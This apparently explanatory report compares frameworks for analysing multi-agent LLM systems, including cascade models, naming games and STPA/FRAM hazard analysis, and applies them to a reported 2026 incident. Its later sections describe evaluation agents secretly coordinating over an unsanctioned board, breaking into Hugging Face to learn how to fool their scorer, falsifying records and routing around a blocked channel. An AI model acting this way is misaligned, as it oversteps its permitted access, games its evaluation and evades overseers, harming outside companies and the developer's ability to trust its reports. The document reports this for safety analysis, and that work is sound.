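Baumann and Starnini (2026) ran a harder test in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measuring individual agents' behavior before predicting the group's. They placed 1,000 agents, all running a small open model from Mistral, on artificial social networks. Each agent saw a political post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it too.

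To forecast how far each post would spread, the researchers questioned a single agent 200 times for every combination of post, number of contacts and number of those contacts who had shared it. An agent in the network decides again whenever another contact shares the post. If it shares with probability 0.1 after one contact has shared and 0.2 after two, the probability that it has shared after both decisions is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The researchers used such probabilities to calculate each post's spread on each network.

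The forecasts closely matched the full runs, including the share of initial sharers at which a post began to spread widely instead of staying local. One post spread slightly earlier than predicted. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights spread from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%.

Forecasts that ignored the number of contacts failed. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A calculation that used one average response for all agents predicted that posts would take over a network with hubs (agents with very many contacts) from almost no initial sharers. In the full runs, posts took over only when 6% to 15% of agents shared them initially.

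Baumann and Starnini say they expected the match because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. The method would be much less practical for the repair system's coder, which also reads the feedback from earlier rounds.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents with memory can settle on shared habits. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten and scored points if the letters matched. Each agent remembered its last five turns, and the prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter, and with three of the models this happened within 15 rounds.

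The groups also favored particular letters when the individuals did not. In a game with only Q and M, an agent running Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. After two failed turns, however, its choices depended on the letters. An agent that had played M and then Q, and met the other letter both times, chose M next with probability 0.85, but one that had played Q and then M under the same conditions chose Q with probability only 0.45. Differences like this accumulated until groups usually settled on M.

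Flint Ashery and colleagues then added "committed" agents that always used the losing letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to as many as 100,000 simulated agents. The simulations used tables of a model's choice probabilities for each possible memory instead of calling the model every turn. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had extracted these tables from four models. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% in random positions and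 35% in the least connected. The three placements ranked in the same order in every condition.

The network connecting the agents could also change whether they agreed. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement when everyone could meet everyone, but always did when each had about four fixed neighbors. Agreement disappeared again when the simulation reshuffled the neighbors before every turn, so it depended on repeated contact between the same agents.

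Network structure did not usually determine which convention won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In the 10,000-agent simulations in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a standard measure of connectivity failed to explain the outcome, and populations of four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims. The classical assumption that agents average their neighbors' opinions gave reasonable predictions for one step but the wrong final result. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), group size and the tendency to talk to like-minded agents affected how opinions spread, but whether opinion shifted at all depended on the model. Network structure seems to matter more for speed and for vulnerability to a committed minority than for where an undisturbed population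 ends up.

Forecasts of this kind are more accurate for larger populations. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that as populations grow, the critical share of committed agents becomes more predictable and approaches the calculated value. This approach therefore suits the thousand copies better than the four components inside one of them.

### The case for a systems theory

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers focus too much on what single models can do, and so underestimate both the abilities and the risks of the systems they build. The paper defines a system as having "functional agency" if it acts toward an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first condition. The paper argues that a group of simple agents interacting with people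 and an environment can have more functional agency than any member has alone. It doesn't claim that a systems theory would solve current risks immediately.

Other researchers have proposed lists of what could go wrong. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, sort risks by scale:

- Micro: two to five agents gradually come to mean different things by the same words, or one passes on a hidden instruction to another.
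- Meso: dozens to hundreds of agents converge on a false belief or build on one another's errors.
- Macro: the whole system escapes its designers' aims, for example through collusion or escalating conflict.

The term "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" has been proposed for the point at which a group of individually well-behaved models becomes unstable. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) write scenarios and look for risks in them. In one scenario, agents that trade electricity on a smart grid imitate one another and make prices swing, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

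Bisconti and colleagues describe their taxonomy as conceptual and preliminary, and parts of it don't fit their own definition, which covers only risks that researchers can't find by testing a single model. For example, the taxonomy includes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers can test for in one model.

### Which claims could be wrong

A claim that no observation could contradict gives no warning. The main claims of the approach differ greatly in this respect.

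| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Errors die out if each case causes fewer than one new case | Frequent large cascades in a population with a measured mean well below 1 |
| A committed minority is strongest in the best-connected positions | A model for which random positions work better |
| Complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents | Very little, because the claim gives no rate |
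| Interacting models become unstable beyond a risk horizon | Nothing, until someone says where the horizon lies |

Perrow's theory also gives no way to measure complexity or coupling, as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins noted in 1999, so it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. Three Mile Island was more foreseeable than the theory suggests, because a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977 and operators there made the same mistake. High-reliability research has the opposite weakness, because people can say that any organization with a bad accident had stopped being highly reliable.

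Even a precise theory can be defended after one of its predictions fails. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), theory predicted that a group of agents using one language model at a very random setting would split into factions, but the group agreed. The paper's explanation is that the boundary between agreement and splitting becomes sharp only in very large groups. That may be right, but it saves the theory only if someone tests larger groups and finds that they split.

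People can end up calling a behavior emergent just because nobody has explained it yet. Darius and colleagues define emergent behavior as behavior that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. By that definition, the preference for M looked emergent when researchers tested agents without memory, but much less so once they measured how an agent responds to each history. Xing and Lin (2025) write in *Looking Forward* that emergent behavior is hard to predict from local rules. Baumann and Starnini's experiment suggests that this is often true of rules measured in the wrong setting.

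An earlier study found that agents stop reaching agreement above a certain group size. In that study, an agent joins the majority with probability ½(tanh(β*m*) + 1), where *m* is the majority's lead and β is how strongly the majority influences the agent. A group of any size can agree if β is above 1, so the limit has to come from β falling as groups grow. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this fall to agents misjudging the majority when they read a long list of opinions. If so, a harness that gave each agent a count of how many agents hold each opinion should remove the limit.

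The word "emergent" is safer as a description of where a property comes from. The cascade threshold, for example, is a property of the whole population, not of any single copy, and we can calculate it.

Passaro and colleagues recount that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of their own benchmark, which led to a successful attack on the company Hugging Face. A useful forecast would have required measuring beforehand how many agents read each message and how often an agent that reads about such a project joins it. These measurements could have shown whether the project was likely to spread, but not that some agent would propose it, because a cascade model assumes that someone has already started.

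## How do safety engineers find hazards without a model of goals?

Safety engineers can find hazards without predicting what any agent will propose or assuming that any part of the system has goals. They start from an outcome that people refuse to accept, such as a crash, work back to the system states that could lead to it, and look for whatever should keep the system out of those states.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

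Traditional hazard methods trace accidents to parts that fail. An engineer estimates how often each part fails and combines the estimates into a figure for the whole system. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way in the system as they do alone, and don't affect one another through feedback. The repair system meets none of these conditions, because the coder's next patch depends on the reviewer's last objection.

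Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats safety as a control problem. In her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe while its controls keep it within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. The controls include valves, software, operators, managers and regulators. An accident happens when they don't enforce a constraint, whether or not any part has failed.

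A controller in this model is any person or program that acts on a process to keep it within its constraints. It chooses actions based on its beliefs about the state of the process, and feedback updates those beliefs. Leveson calls the beliefs a "process model", which is unrelated to the step-by-step models described earlier. Many accidents begin with a wrong belief. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer registers a landing while the craft is still in the air. This happened to the Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface. Such signals were normal for those sensors, but the software's requirements didn't mention them.

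Leveson's longer example is the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. While operators were restarting a reactor, a protection system closed an outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the plant's gas flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure destroyed the reactor. The operators had kept heating it because everyone believed the liquid inside could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.

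*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. A model's high benchmark scores don't establish that the system around it is safe. One healthcare model used the cost of patients' past care as a proxy for illness. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were concerned about bias.

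### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method built on Leveson's accident model. Its first step is to list the losses, which are the outcomes that the system's stakeholders refuse to accept. For the online shop, these might be mishandled orders and lost sales.

The analysts then name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A nuclear plant's release of radioactive material is a hazard, but a wind blowing toward a city isn't, because the plant's engineers can't control the wind. A normal state doesn't count either. An aircraft in flight can crash, but nobody would build aircraft in order to prevent flight. Two hazards will do for the repair system:

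- H-1: The system has delivered a faulty patch as approved.
- H-2: The system has produced a correct patch but doesn't deliver it.

Neither hazard names a component, because naming one this early would distract from other causes. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. For H-1, the system must not deliver a faulty patch as approved, and if it does, someone must detect this and limit the damage. Nothing in the repair system meets the second half, because the harness stops once it has delivered the patch.

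The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows. To find the feedback a controller needs, the analysts write down its responsibility, then the information it needs to carry that out, then possible sources of that information. An aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs to detect skidding, which it can do from the wheels' speed. In the repair system, the planner directs the coder through the plan but runs only once. It gets no feedback, so it can't detect that it named the wrong file.

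An arrow in the diagram means that a command can be sent, not that the receiver will obey it. This suits language models, which may not follow an instruction in a prompt.

In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four types of unsafe control action and say no other type is possible. The table applies them to the reviewer's approval.

| Type | Unsafe approval | Hazard |
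|---|---|---|
| Not given | The reviewer doesn't approve a correct patch that has passed the tests | H-2 |
| Given wrongly | The reviewer approves a patch that also accepts 31 February | H-1 |
| Given at the wrong time | The reviewer approves a version before its test results arrive | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | An approval stays in force after the coder edits the patch again | H-1 |

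The first row leads to a hazard because the run continues. The coder may replace the correct patch, and the harness delivers the latest version at the 20-round limit.

The action in the third row can't happen at present, since the harness calls the reviewer only after the tests pass. The analysts list it anyway, because in STPA they consider the worst case and don't leave out an action just because a safeguard exists. The entry would matter if a developer later ran the tests and the review in parallel to save time.

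The fourth type applies only to commands that continue over time. The reviewer's approval is a single word that ends the run, so this type does not apply to it. It would if the harness stored approvals and used them for later versions.

Each entry describes the true situation, not what the controller believes. If the reviewer approves because it thinks the tests cover every date, that belief is a cause, and analysts cover causes in the fourth step, when they write loss scenarios. Some scenarios explain why a controller would act unsafely. For example, the reviewer might see that all the tests passed but not which dates they covered, or it might see the plan but not the user's original report. Both are cases of missing feedback, which the developer can fix by adding a list of the tested dates or the report to the reviewer's prompt.

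Other scenarios explain how a safe action could have no effect. Suppose the harness looks for the word "approved" and the reviewer writes, "This patch can't be approved yet." The harness finds the word and ends the run. The reviewer judged correctly and the code ran as written, but the user still gets a faulty patch marked as approved. A separate yes-or-no field for the verdict would prevent this.

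Writing scenarios depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for them, partly to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to spot.

### Evidence that the method finds more

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the others found and many more. They have promoted the method for years, so this claim needs independent support. Leveson acknowledges that few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses.

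The comparison she considers most useful took place at a fertilizer plant. One expert team used HAZOP, a standard method in which engineers look for deviations from normal conditions, such as no flow through a pipe. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which did not know about the fire, found the problem with less than half the people in less than half the time. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered one plant and one team per method, so the difference may come partly from the teams.

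Finding a hazard also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that in disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people in the organization knew about the danger, but social and economic pressures kept it from acting. At Moerdijk, the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, without an explosion.

### Harm from ordinary variation

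Engineers use STPA to look for missing or unsafe controls, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for harm that arises while every control works. FRAM's developer, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, warns in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018) that it requires a different way of thinking from traditional methods. Patriarca (2020) dates FRAM's first description to 2004, when the "A" still stood for "Accident".

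Hollnagel bases the method on four principles: successes and failures come from the same source, people constantly make approximate adjustments to their work, outcomes can emerge without a single cause, and variations in several activities can reinforce one another. He calls this last effect functional resonance.

An analyst describes each activity, or function, by up to six aspects. For the repair system's review, the *input* is the change, the *output* is an approval or a list of objections, and the *precondition* is that the tests have passed. The *resource* is space in the model's context window, the *control* is the reviewer's instructions, and the *time* is the number of rounds left. When one function's output serves as an aspect of another, the two are coupled, and variation in one can affect the other.

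Suppose that from one patch to the next, the tester writes more or fewer tests, the coder's explanation is more or less persuasive, and the reviewer reads more or less closely. Either thorough tests or a close review is enough to prevent harm. But if few tests, a persuasive explanation and a quick review coincide, the patch that accepts 31 February gets through, even though each component behaved within its usual range. The remedy is to change how the functions depend on one another, for example by having the harness request a second review whenever the tester writes few tests.

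### Three methods applied to a coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied both methods and a third to a coding agent that works inside the company that develops it. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

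They modeled a generic developer of advanced AI, based on public documents such as the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on individual models, and legislation. They assumed the developer already had access controls, monitoring and human code review, and looked for hazards that would remain.

The third method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks whether the written plan for a system is complete and consistent. It yielded about 50 items. The public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail but give much less detail about who writes and updates the rules behind them. They name no person or team to carry out four actions, including incident reporting. They also give someone the authority to extend an agent's deployment but name nobody with the authority to cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps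 in the public record, and that the companies may have filled them internally.

Their STPA example concerns the company's oversight staff, who can shut down a running agent. The shutdown command is unsafe if it comes after the agent has done harm. The delay might come from a slow decision procedure or late information, so the staff could make the right decision and still act too late.

With FRAM, they found four patterns in which ordinary work could weaken a well-designed set of controls:

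- People adjust several safeguards for sensible reasons, and the safeguards weaken together.
- A new model replaces the old one, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent gradually become the standard for judging its later work.
- Human reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, so their judgment is less independent.

The last pattern also fits the repair run in which the reviewer dropped its objection after the coder pointed to the plan. The researchers discarded two other patterns, one of them because it was unrealistic given the controls they assumed.

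None of these findings shows that a problem exists at any company. FRAM needs observations of how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how people should work. The researchers also set aside FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, because AI agents vary a great deal. Language models helped generate the candidate scenarios and patterns, which may have skewed the selection. The researchers caution that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which they consider valuable partly because others can inspect each judgment. Developers would have to check each result against their company's actual controls before using it.

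### What can go wrong with human control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled a list of prompts to help analysts write loss scenarios for any system containing AI. The list goes through each part of one simple loop, in which people control a process that includes an AI.

The people in control may have no adequate safety rules, act too slowly, or depend so much on the AI that they are unwilling to switch it off. They may also have wrong beliefs about the AI, either underestimating it or overestimating it and relying on it for work it can't do. The AI may not carry out a command, sometimes for a good reason, such as recognizing that the command would put the system in a dangerous state. Commands and feedback may also be late or wrong.

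Control can also decay without any visible failure. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson's work, describe organizations that become complacent because nothing has gone wrong, until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. They recommend regular audits and checks on every planned change, which could have caught the changed catalyst at Moerdijk.

Their analysis leaves out interactions among AI agents, so it applies to the repair system only if the analyst treats the whole system as one process under human control. They tested the list on a single hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats for bomb threats, and didn't compare it with other approaches. They also say that no hazard method can guarantee a complete list.

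Seven of the 16 scenarios described in the paper's main text involve an AI whose goals or priorities differ from what its controllers intended or expected. Each mismatch is one possible cause among others, and the analyst can record it without knowing what the AI's goal is.

### Constraints without probabilities or plans

These methods give a developer a list of states that the system must not enter and a list of missing feedback, but no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that calculating the probability of a failure requires treating it as a random event, which doesn't work for software or people. Leveson instead defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because estimates based on public documents would look more reliable than they are. The analysis of the repair system therefore doesn't show whether the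 developer should fix the harness's word search or the reviewer's missing feedback first. To decide, the developer would need to count how often each problem occurs in the trajectories.

The methods also don't predict what a component will do when a constraint blocks it. FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent adapting its behavior to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. STPA can include deliberate causes, which Leveson says it does not distinguish from accidental ones. But an analyst who writes "the agent does not follow the command" has recorded a possibility without working out what the agent would do instead. Expected-utility theory predicts that a blocked maximizer will switch to the next-best route, but STPA gives the analyst no way to derive this.

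A constraint on the system's state covers even routes that nobody has thought of. The rule that unapproved code must never reach the live shop applies however the code gets there. But a control that enforces the rule may cover only the routes its designer knew about. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a reply to Perrow's theory that some systems will inevitably have accidents, accepts that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system. It argues that they can still prevent whole classes of accidents, most effectively by removing the hazard instead of adding backups. The shop's developer could follow this advice by giving the repair system no access to the live shop and having a person install each patch. That person could still install a faulty patch that the reviewer had wrongly approved.

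## How do the frameworks compare on the same failures?

When a reviewer approves a faulty patch, the frameworks differ on why the system produced it, how often this will happen again and what would prevent it. The table compares expected-utility theory and hazard analysis with the other four frameworks.

| Framework | What it describes | Data it needs | What it forecasts | What would refute it | What it misses |
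|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility theory | Choices by an agent with one utility function | The agent's utilities and beliefs | The next action, and the substitute if someone blocks it | Choices that cycle or change with the wording | Failures that no component aims at |
| Process model | Moves between the states of a run | Many trajectories from one setting | Rates of success and failure, length of runs | New runs in the same setting with other rates | Outcomes absent from the logs, responses to a change |
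| Control theory | Correction through feedback | A measurable state, a target, gain and delay | Whether a loop settles, swings or drifts | A loop within its stability limit that keeps swinging | Searches for a new route, changes of target |
| Organizational theory | Roles, information and authority | Prompts, permissions, records of hand-offs | Where information gets lost and whose view prevails | Failures that persist when roles and information change | Weaknesses that all members share |
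| Complex-systems analysis | Agents that influence one another | How an agent responds to others, and who is linked to whom | Thresholds and the size of cascades | Frequent large cascades below the measured threshold | Who starts, and what a single agent does next |
| Hazard analysis | Unsafe states and the controls against them | The design, and the losses to avoid | Which losses are possible | An accident that the list of scenarios left out | How likely each loss is, and what a blocked component does |

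The observations in the fifth column refute a particular model, not the whole framework. If new runs contradict a Markov chain, the observer can fit another chain. An expected-utility model can be tested this way only after the observer has fixed what utility may depend on.

### Six forecasts for one bad patch

Suppose the tester tries a single date, 29 February 2000, and the coder adds a special case that accepts exactly that date. The tests pass and the reviewer approves. A customer born on 29 February 1996 still can't register.

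Expected-utility theory gives a forecast only if the observer knows what the coder values. A coder that values passing the tests will choose the special case whenever it takes less effort than a real fix or is more likely to pass, while a coder that values customers being able to register will never knowingly choose it. The remedy is to change what earns the reward, for example by training the coder on tasks where a fix counts only if it works on hidden dates.

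A process model can estimate how often this failure occurs without assuming a reason for the patch. With the probabilities used earlier, 14% of runs end in an accepted wrong fix, and a stricter reviewer would cut this to 9%. In control theory, the test suite is a sensor that can't detect this error, so extra rounds won't help and the developer should improve the tests.

An observer using organizational theory would check what information each component had. If the tester worked from the plan and the reviewer never saw the user's report, no component could have noticed the gap. The remedy is to give the report to both. In hazard analysis, the patch is an instance of H-1, a faulty patch delivered as approved, which the analyst lists whether or not it has ever happened. The analyst would require a check that doesn't depend on the coder or the tester, and a way to detect bad patches after delivery.

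Complex-systems analysis makes no prediction about a single patch. It applies if other runs copy the patch, as they might in a system like AgentForge that saves accepted fixes as examples. The remedy is to limit how many runs can reuse a fix before someone has checked it.

Control theory, organizational theory and hazard analysis all lead to roughly the same repair here, namely better tests from a better source. If it works, the developer still won't know which explanation was right.

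### What happens when the developer forbids the patch

The forecasts conflict once the developer bans special cases. Suppose half of the accepted wrong patches are special cases. In each round of the original system, 30% of runs end in a correct fix, 2.5% in a special case and 2.5% in another wrong patch. After the ban, the harness rejects every special case and starts another round.

A process model with fixed rates assumes that the coder keeps writing the same mixture of patches. The special cases then lead to extra rounds, and the share of runs that end in a wrong fix falls from 14% to 0.025 / 0.325 ≈ 7.7%. A goal-based model predicts that a coder intent on passing will look for another way to pass, such as accepting every date in February. If the coder succeeds as often as before, the share of wrong fixes stays at 14%. About 150 runs would be enough to distinguish 7.7% from 14% with 80%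 power at the 5% significance level.

Some substitution can happen without a goal. Even with fixed rates, the other wrong patches end slightly more runs than before (7.7% instead of 7.1%), because rejected runs get another chance to produce one. The coder may also avoid special cases only because the harness's error message mentions them. The developer can test this by rejecting special cases without a reason. A coder that tracks what passes should still switch to something else after a few rejections, while one that only follows the message should keep trying special cases.

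### Four tests

Four tests help tell the explanations apart: blocking the route, rerunning the system on the same bug, swapping the model while keeping the harness and prompts, and changing what each component sees, writes or approves.

| Cause of the bad patch | Run it again | Block the route | Swap the model | Rewire the components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model aims to pass the tests | Usually a patch that passes without a fix | Another way to pass appears | The failure may vanish | The model finds a way around the new arrangement |
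| The model has a fixed habit | Usually the same patch | The same patch returns and fails | The failure may vanish | Little changes |
| A component lacks information | Patches with the same gap | Other patches with the same gap | Little changes | The failure vanishes |
| The model errs at random | Different errors each time | The other errors continue at their old rates | The rate changes | Checks that err independently catch more |

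No single test is enough. A patch that comes back in 95 of 100 runs could reflect an aim, a habit or a missing fact, and only the other three tests can distinguish these. Swapping models may not reveal a habit, because models from different companies learn from similar data and may share it. Rewiring has to change one thing at a time. If the developer gives the tester the user's report and also replaces the reviewer's prompt, a better result won't show which change mattered.

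The causes can also combine. Shen and colleagues' comparison of a team with a single agent was a rewiring test, and their comparison of Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 was a swap. The business plans differed in how ethical they were in both comparisons, so neither the model nor the team structure alone explains the failure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well several of its models could hack. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

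METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. The agents sent the more than 70,000 messages and files mentioned earlier over an unsanctioned message board in less than a week. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and entered its production systems.

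Most of the activity came from agents with tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these were 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents named owners for shared files and posted holds and vetoes. They often followed these conventions, but sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause.

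In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the benchmark. METR found that they already had a way to work out any flag. They had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

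The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't check these labels in detail, and the classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident.

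### What each framework could have forecast

A framework deserves credit for predicting this incident only if someone could have used it to make the forecast by 7 July, when OpenAI resumed the evaluations. OpenAI's records contained warnings by then. Its technical report describes agents leaving one another messages and using strangers' exposed credentials in May, then gaining unauthorized control of an internal service in June.

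Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Cotra, one of METR's investigators, got wrong when she began, even though the attack was already public. She underestimated the number of agents and the amount of messaging, and assumed that the agents wanted the answers. She also didn't expect them to make sacrifices for one another or to go to such lengths to falsify their own records.

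**Hazard analysis** would probably have given the most useful warning. "An agent under evaluation can act on outside systems" is an obvious hazard. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, compared this incident with others from the summer in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) and found the same three conditions in all of them: some safety classifiers were off, nobody monitored the agents in real time, and some path to the internet existed. An analyst could have found all three by studying the design. But a list of hazards would not have shown that this one was more urgent than the others.

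The missing monitor also fits **control theory**. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents were using the board, so a correction that took days would have come too late. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Control theory's formulas for gain and delay add little, because for most of the week there was no correction to analyze. In hindsight, the agents' own loop resembles the one with the faulty load test, because they kept correcting an error that existed only in their mistaken picture of the scorer.

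**Expected-utility theory** predicts that a blocked agent will look for another route, and OpenAI accidentally tested this. In early July it closed a known route and rebuilt the service that carried the first message board, wiping the board. By 8 July, agents had set up another board by a different method. Fixed rates for the old methods would not have predicted this. But the model behind most of the new activity had trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised messaging, so habit may explain part of the result.

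The scoring also made cheating attractive. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report by Fortune, describes an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors, who found that an agent received the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. If a pass is worth 1 and both kinds of failure are worth 0, cheating with a chance *q* of success has an expected utility of *q*, which is higher than that of admitting defeat whenever *q* is above 0. If getting caught scored −1, the expected utility of cheating would be *q* − (1 − *q*), which is higher than that of admitting defeat only when *q* exceeds 50%.

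METR found that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts in order to gather information for the others. An agent maximizing only its own score would not have done this. One agent that believed it had already spoiled its chances reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with little chance of success loses little by such a sacrifice, but it has a reason to make it only if it also values the others' success. An observer can add that value to the utility function afterwards, but expected-utility theory can be made to fit any behavior this way.

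IST, writing before METR's report, concluded that the agents were focused on their tasks and had no broader goal. OpenAI later described agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead sought access and information for the group. So an observer who knew each agent's assigned goal would still have made some wrong forecasts.

A **process model** would have predicted the start of the incident better than its course. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%. OpenAI also found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent could do, as expected if every extra step carries a risk. But once the agents had found one another, their runs were no longer independent. OpenAI's account of the earlier runs also includes no break-in to another company's servers,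 so a chain fitted to those logs would have had no state for a break-in.

**Complex-systems analysis** explains the spread. Among 533 agents already established on the board, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that a way in worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal model, and copies of a model tend to respond alike. But without the measurements described earlier, an observer could have said only that a large cascade was possible. OpenAI also launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, which explains some of the growth that might look like contagion.

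Someone using **organizational theory** could have expected agents to defer to others who sounded authoritative. One agent paused because it recognized that the attack was outside its task, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The theory also explains why a thousand agents with shared files needed owners and vetoes. It doesn't explain why the agents formed an organization at all, since OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. METR also noticed almost no free-riding, though economists would expect many members of such a large group to leave the work to others.

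The theory applies more directly to OpenAI's staff. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board. They advised that the run didn't need to stop. Another team had seen similar behavior in late May. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know how significant the messaging was.

### The four tests applied to the incident

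Of the four tests, only the accidental block of early July took place during the events themselves. According to IST's summary of OpenAI's first disclosure, earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up, which hints at the effect of swapping the model. But the model responsible was both more capable and more persistent, so this comparison can't separate a stronger drive to pass from a greater ability to do so. The internal model's 95% share doesn't settle the question either, because METR's report doesn't give the number of agents of each model that OpenAI launched.

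The most striking result is for rewiring. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the results don't show whether the improvement came from controls that work even if the model disobeys or from instructions that the model happened to follow.

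After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and METR could study its transcripts but not query it. Nobody outside the company can therefore check how often the same model would do this again in the same setting.

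## Is a system safer if it is not modeled as a utility maximizer?

OpenAI reduced its model's attacks on infrastructure by running it with a different harness and system prompt. If the company's staff had only stopped describing the agents as goal-seekers, the agents would have behaved as before. The claim that changing a system makes it safer is therefore separate from the claim that describing it differently does, though people often confuse the two.

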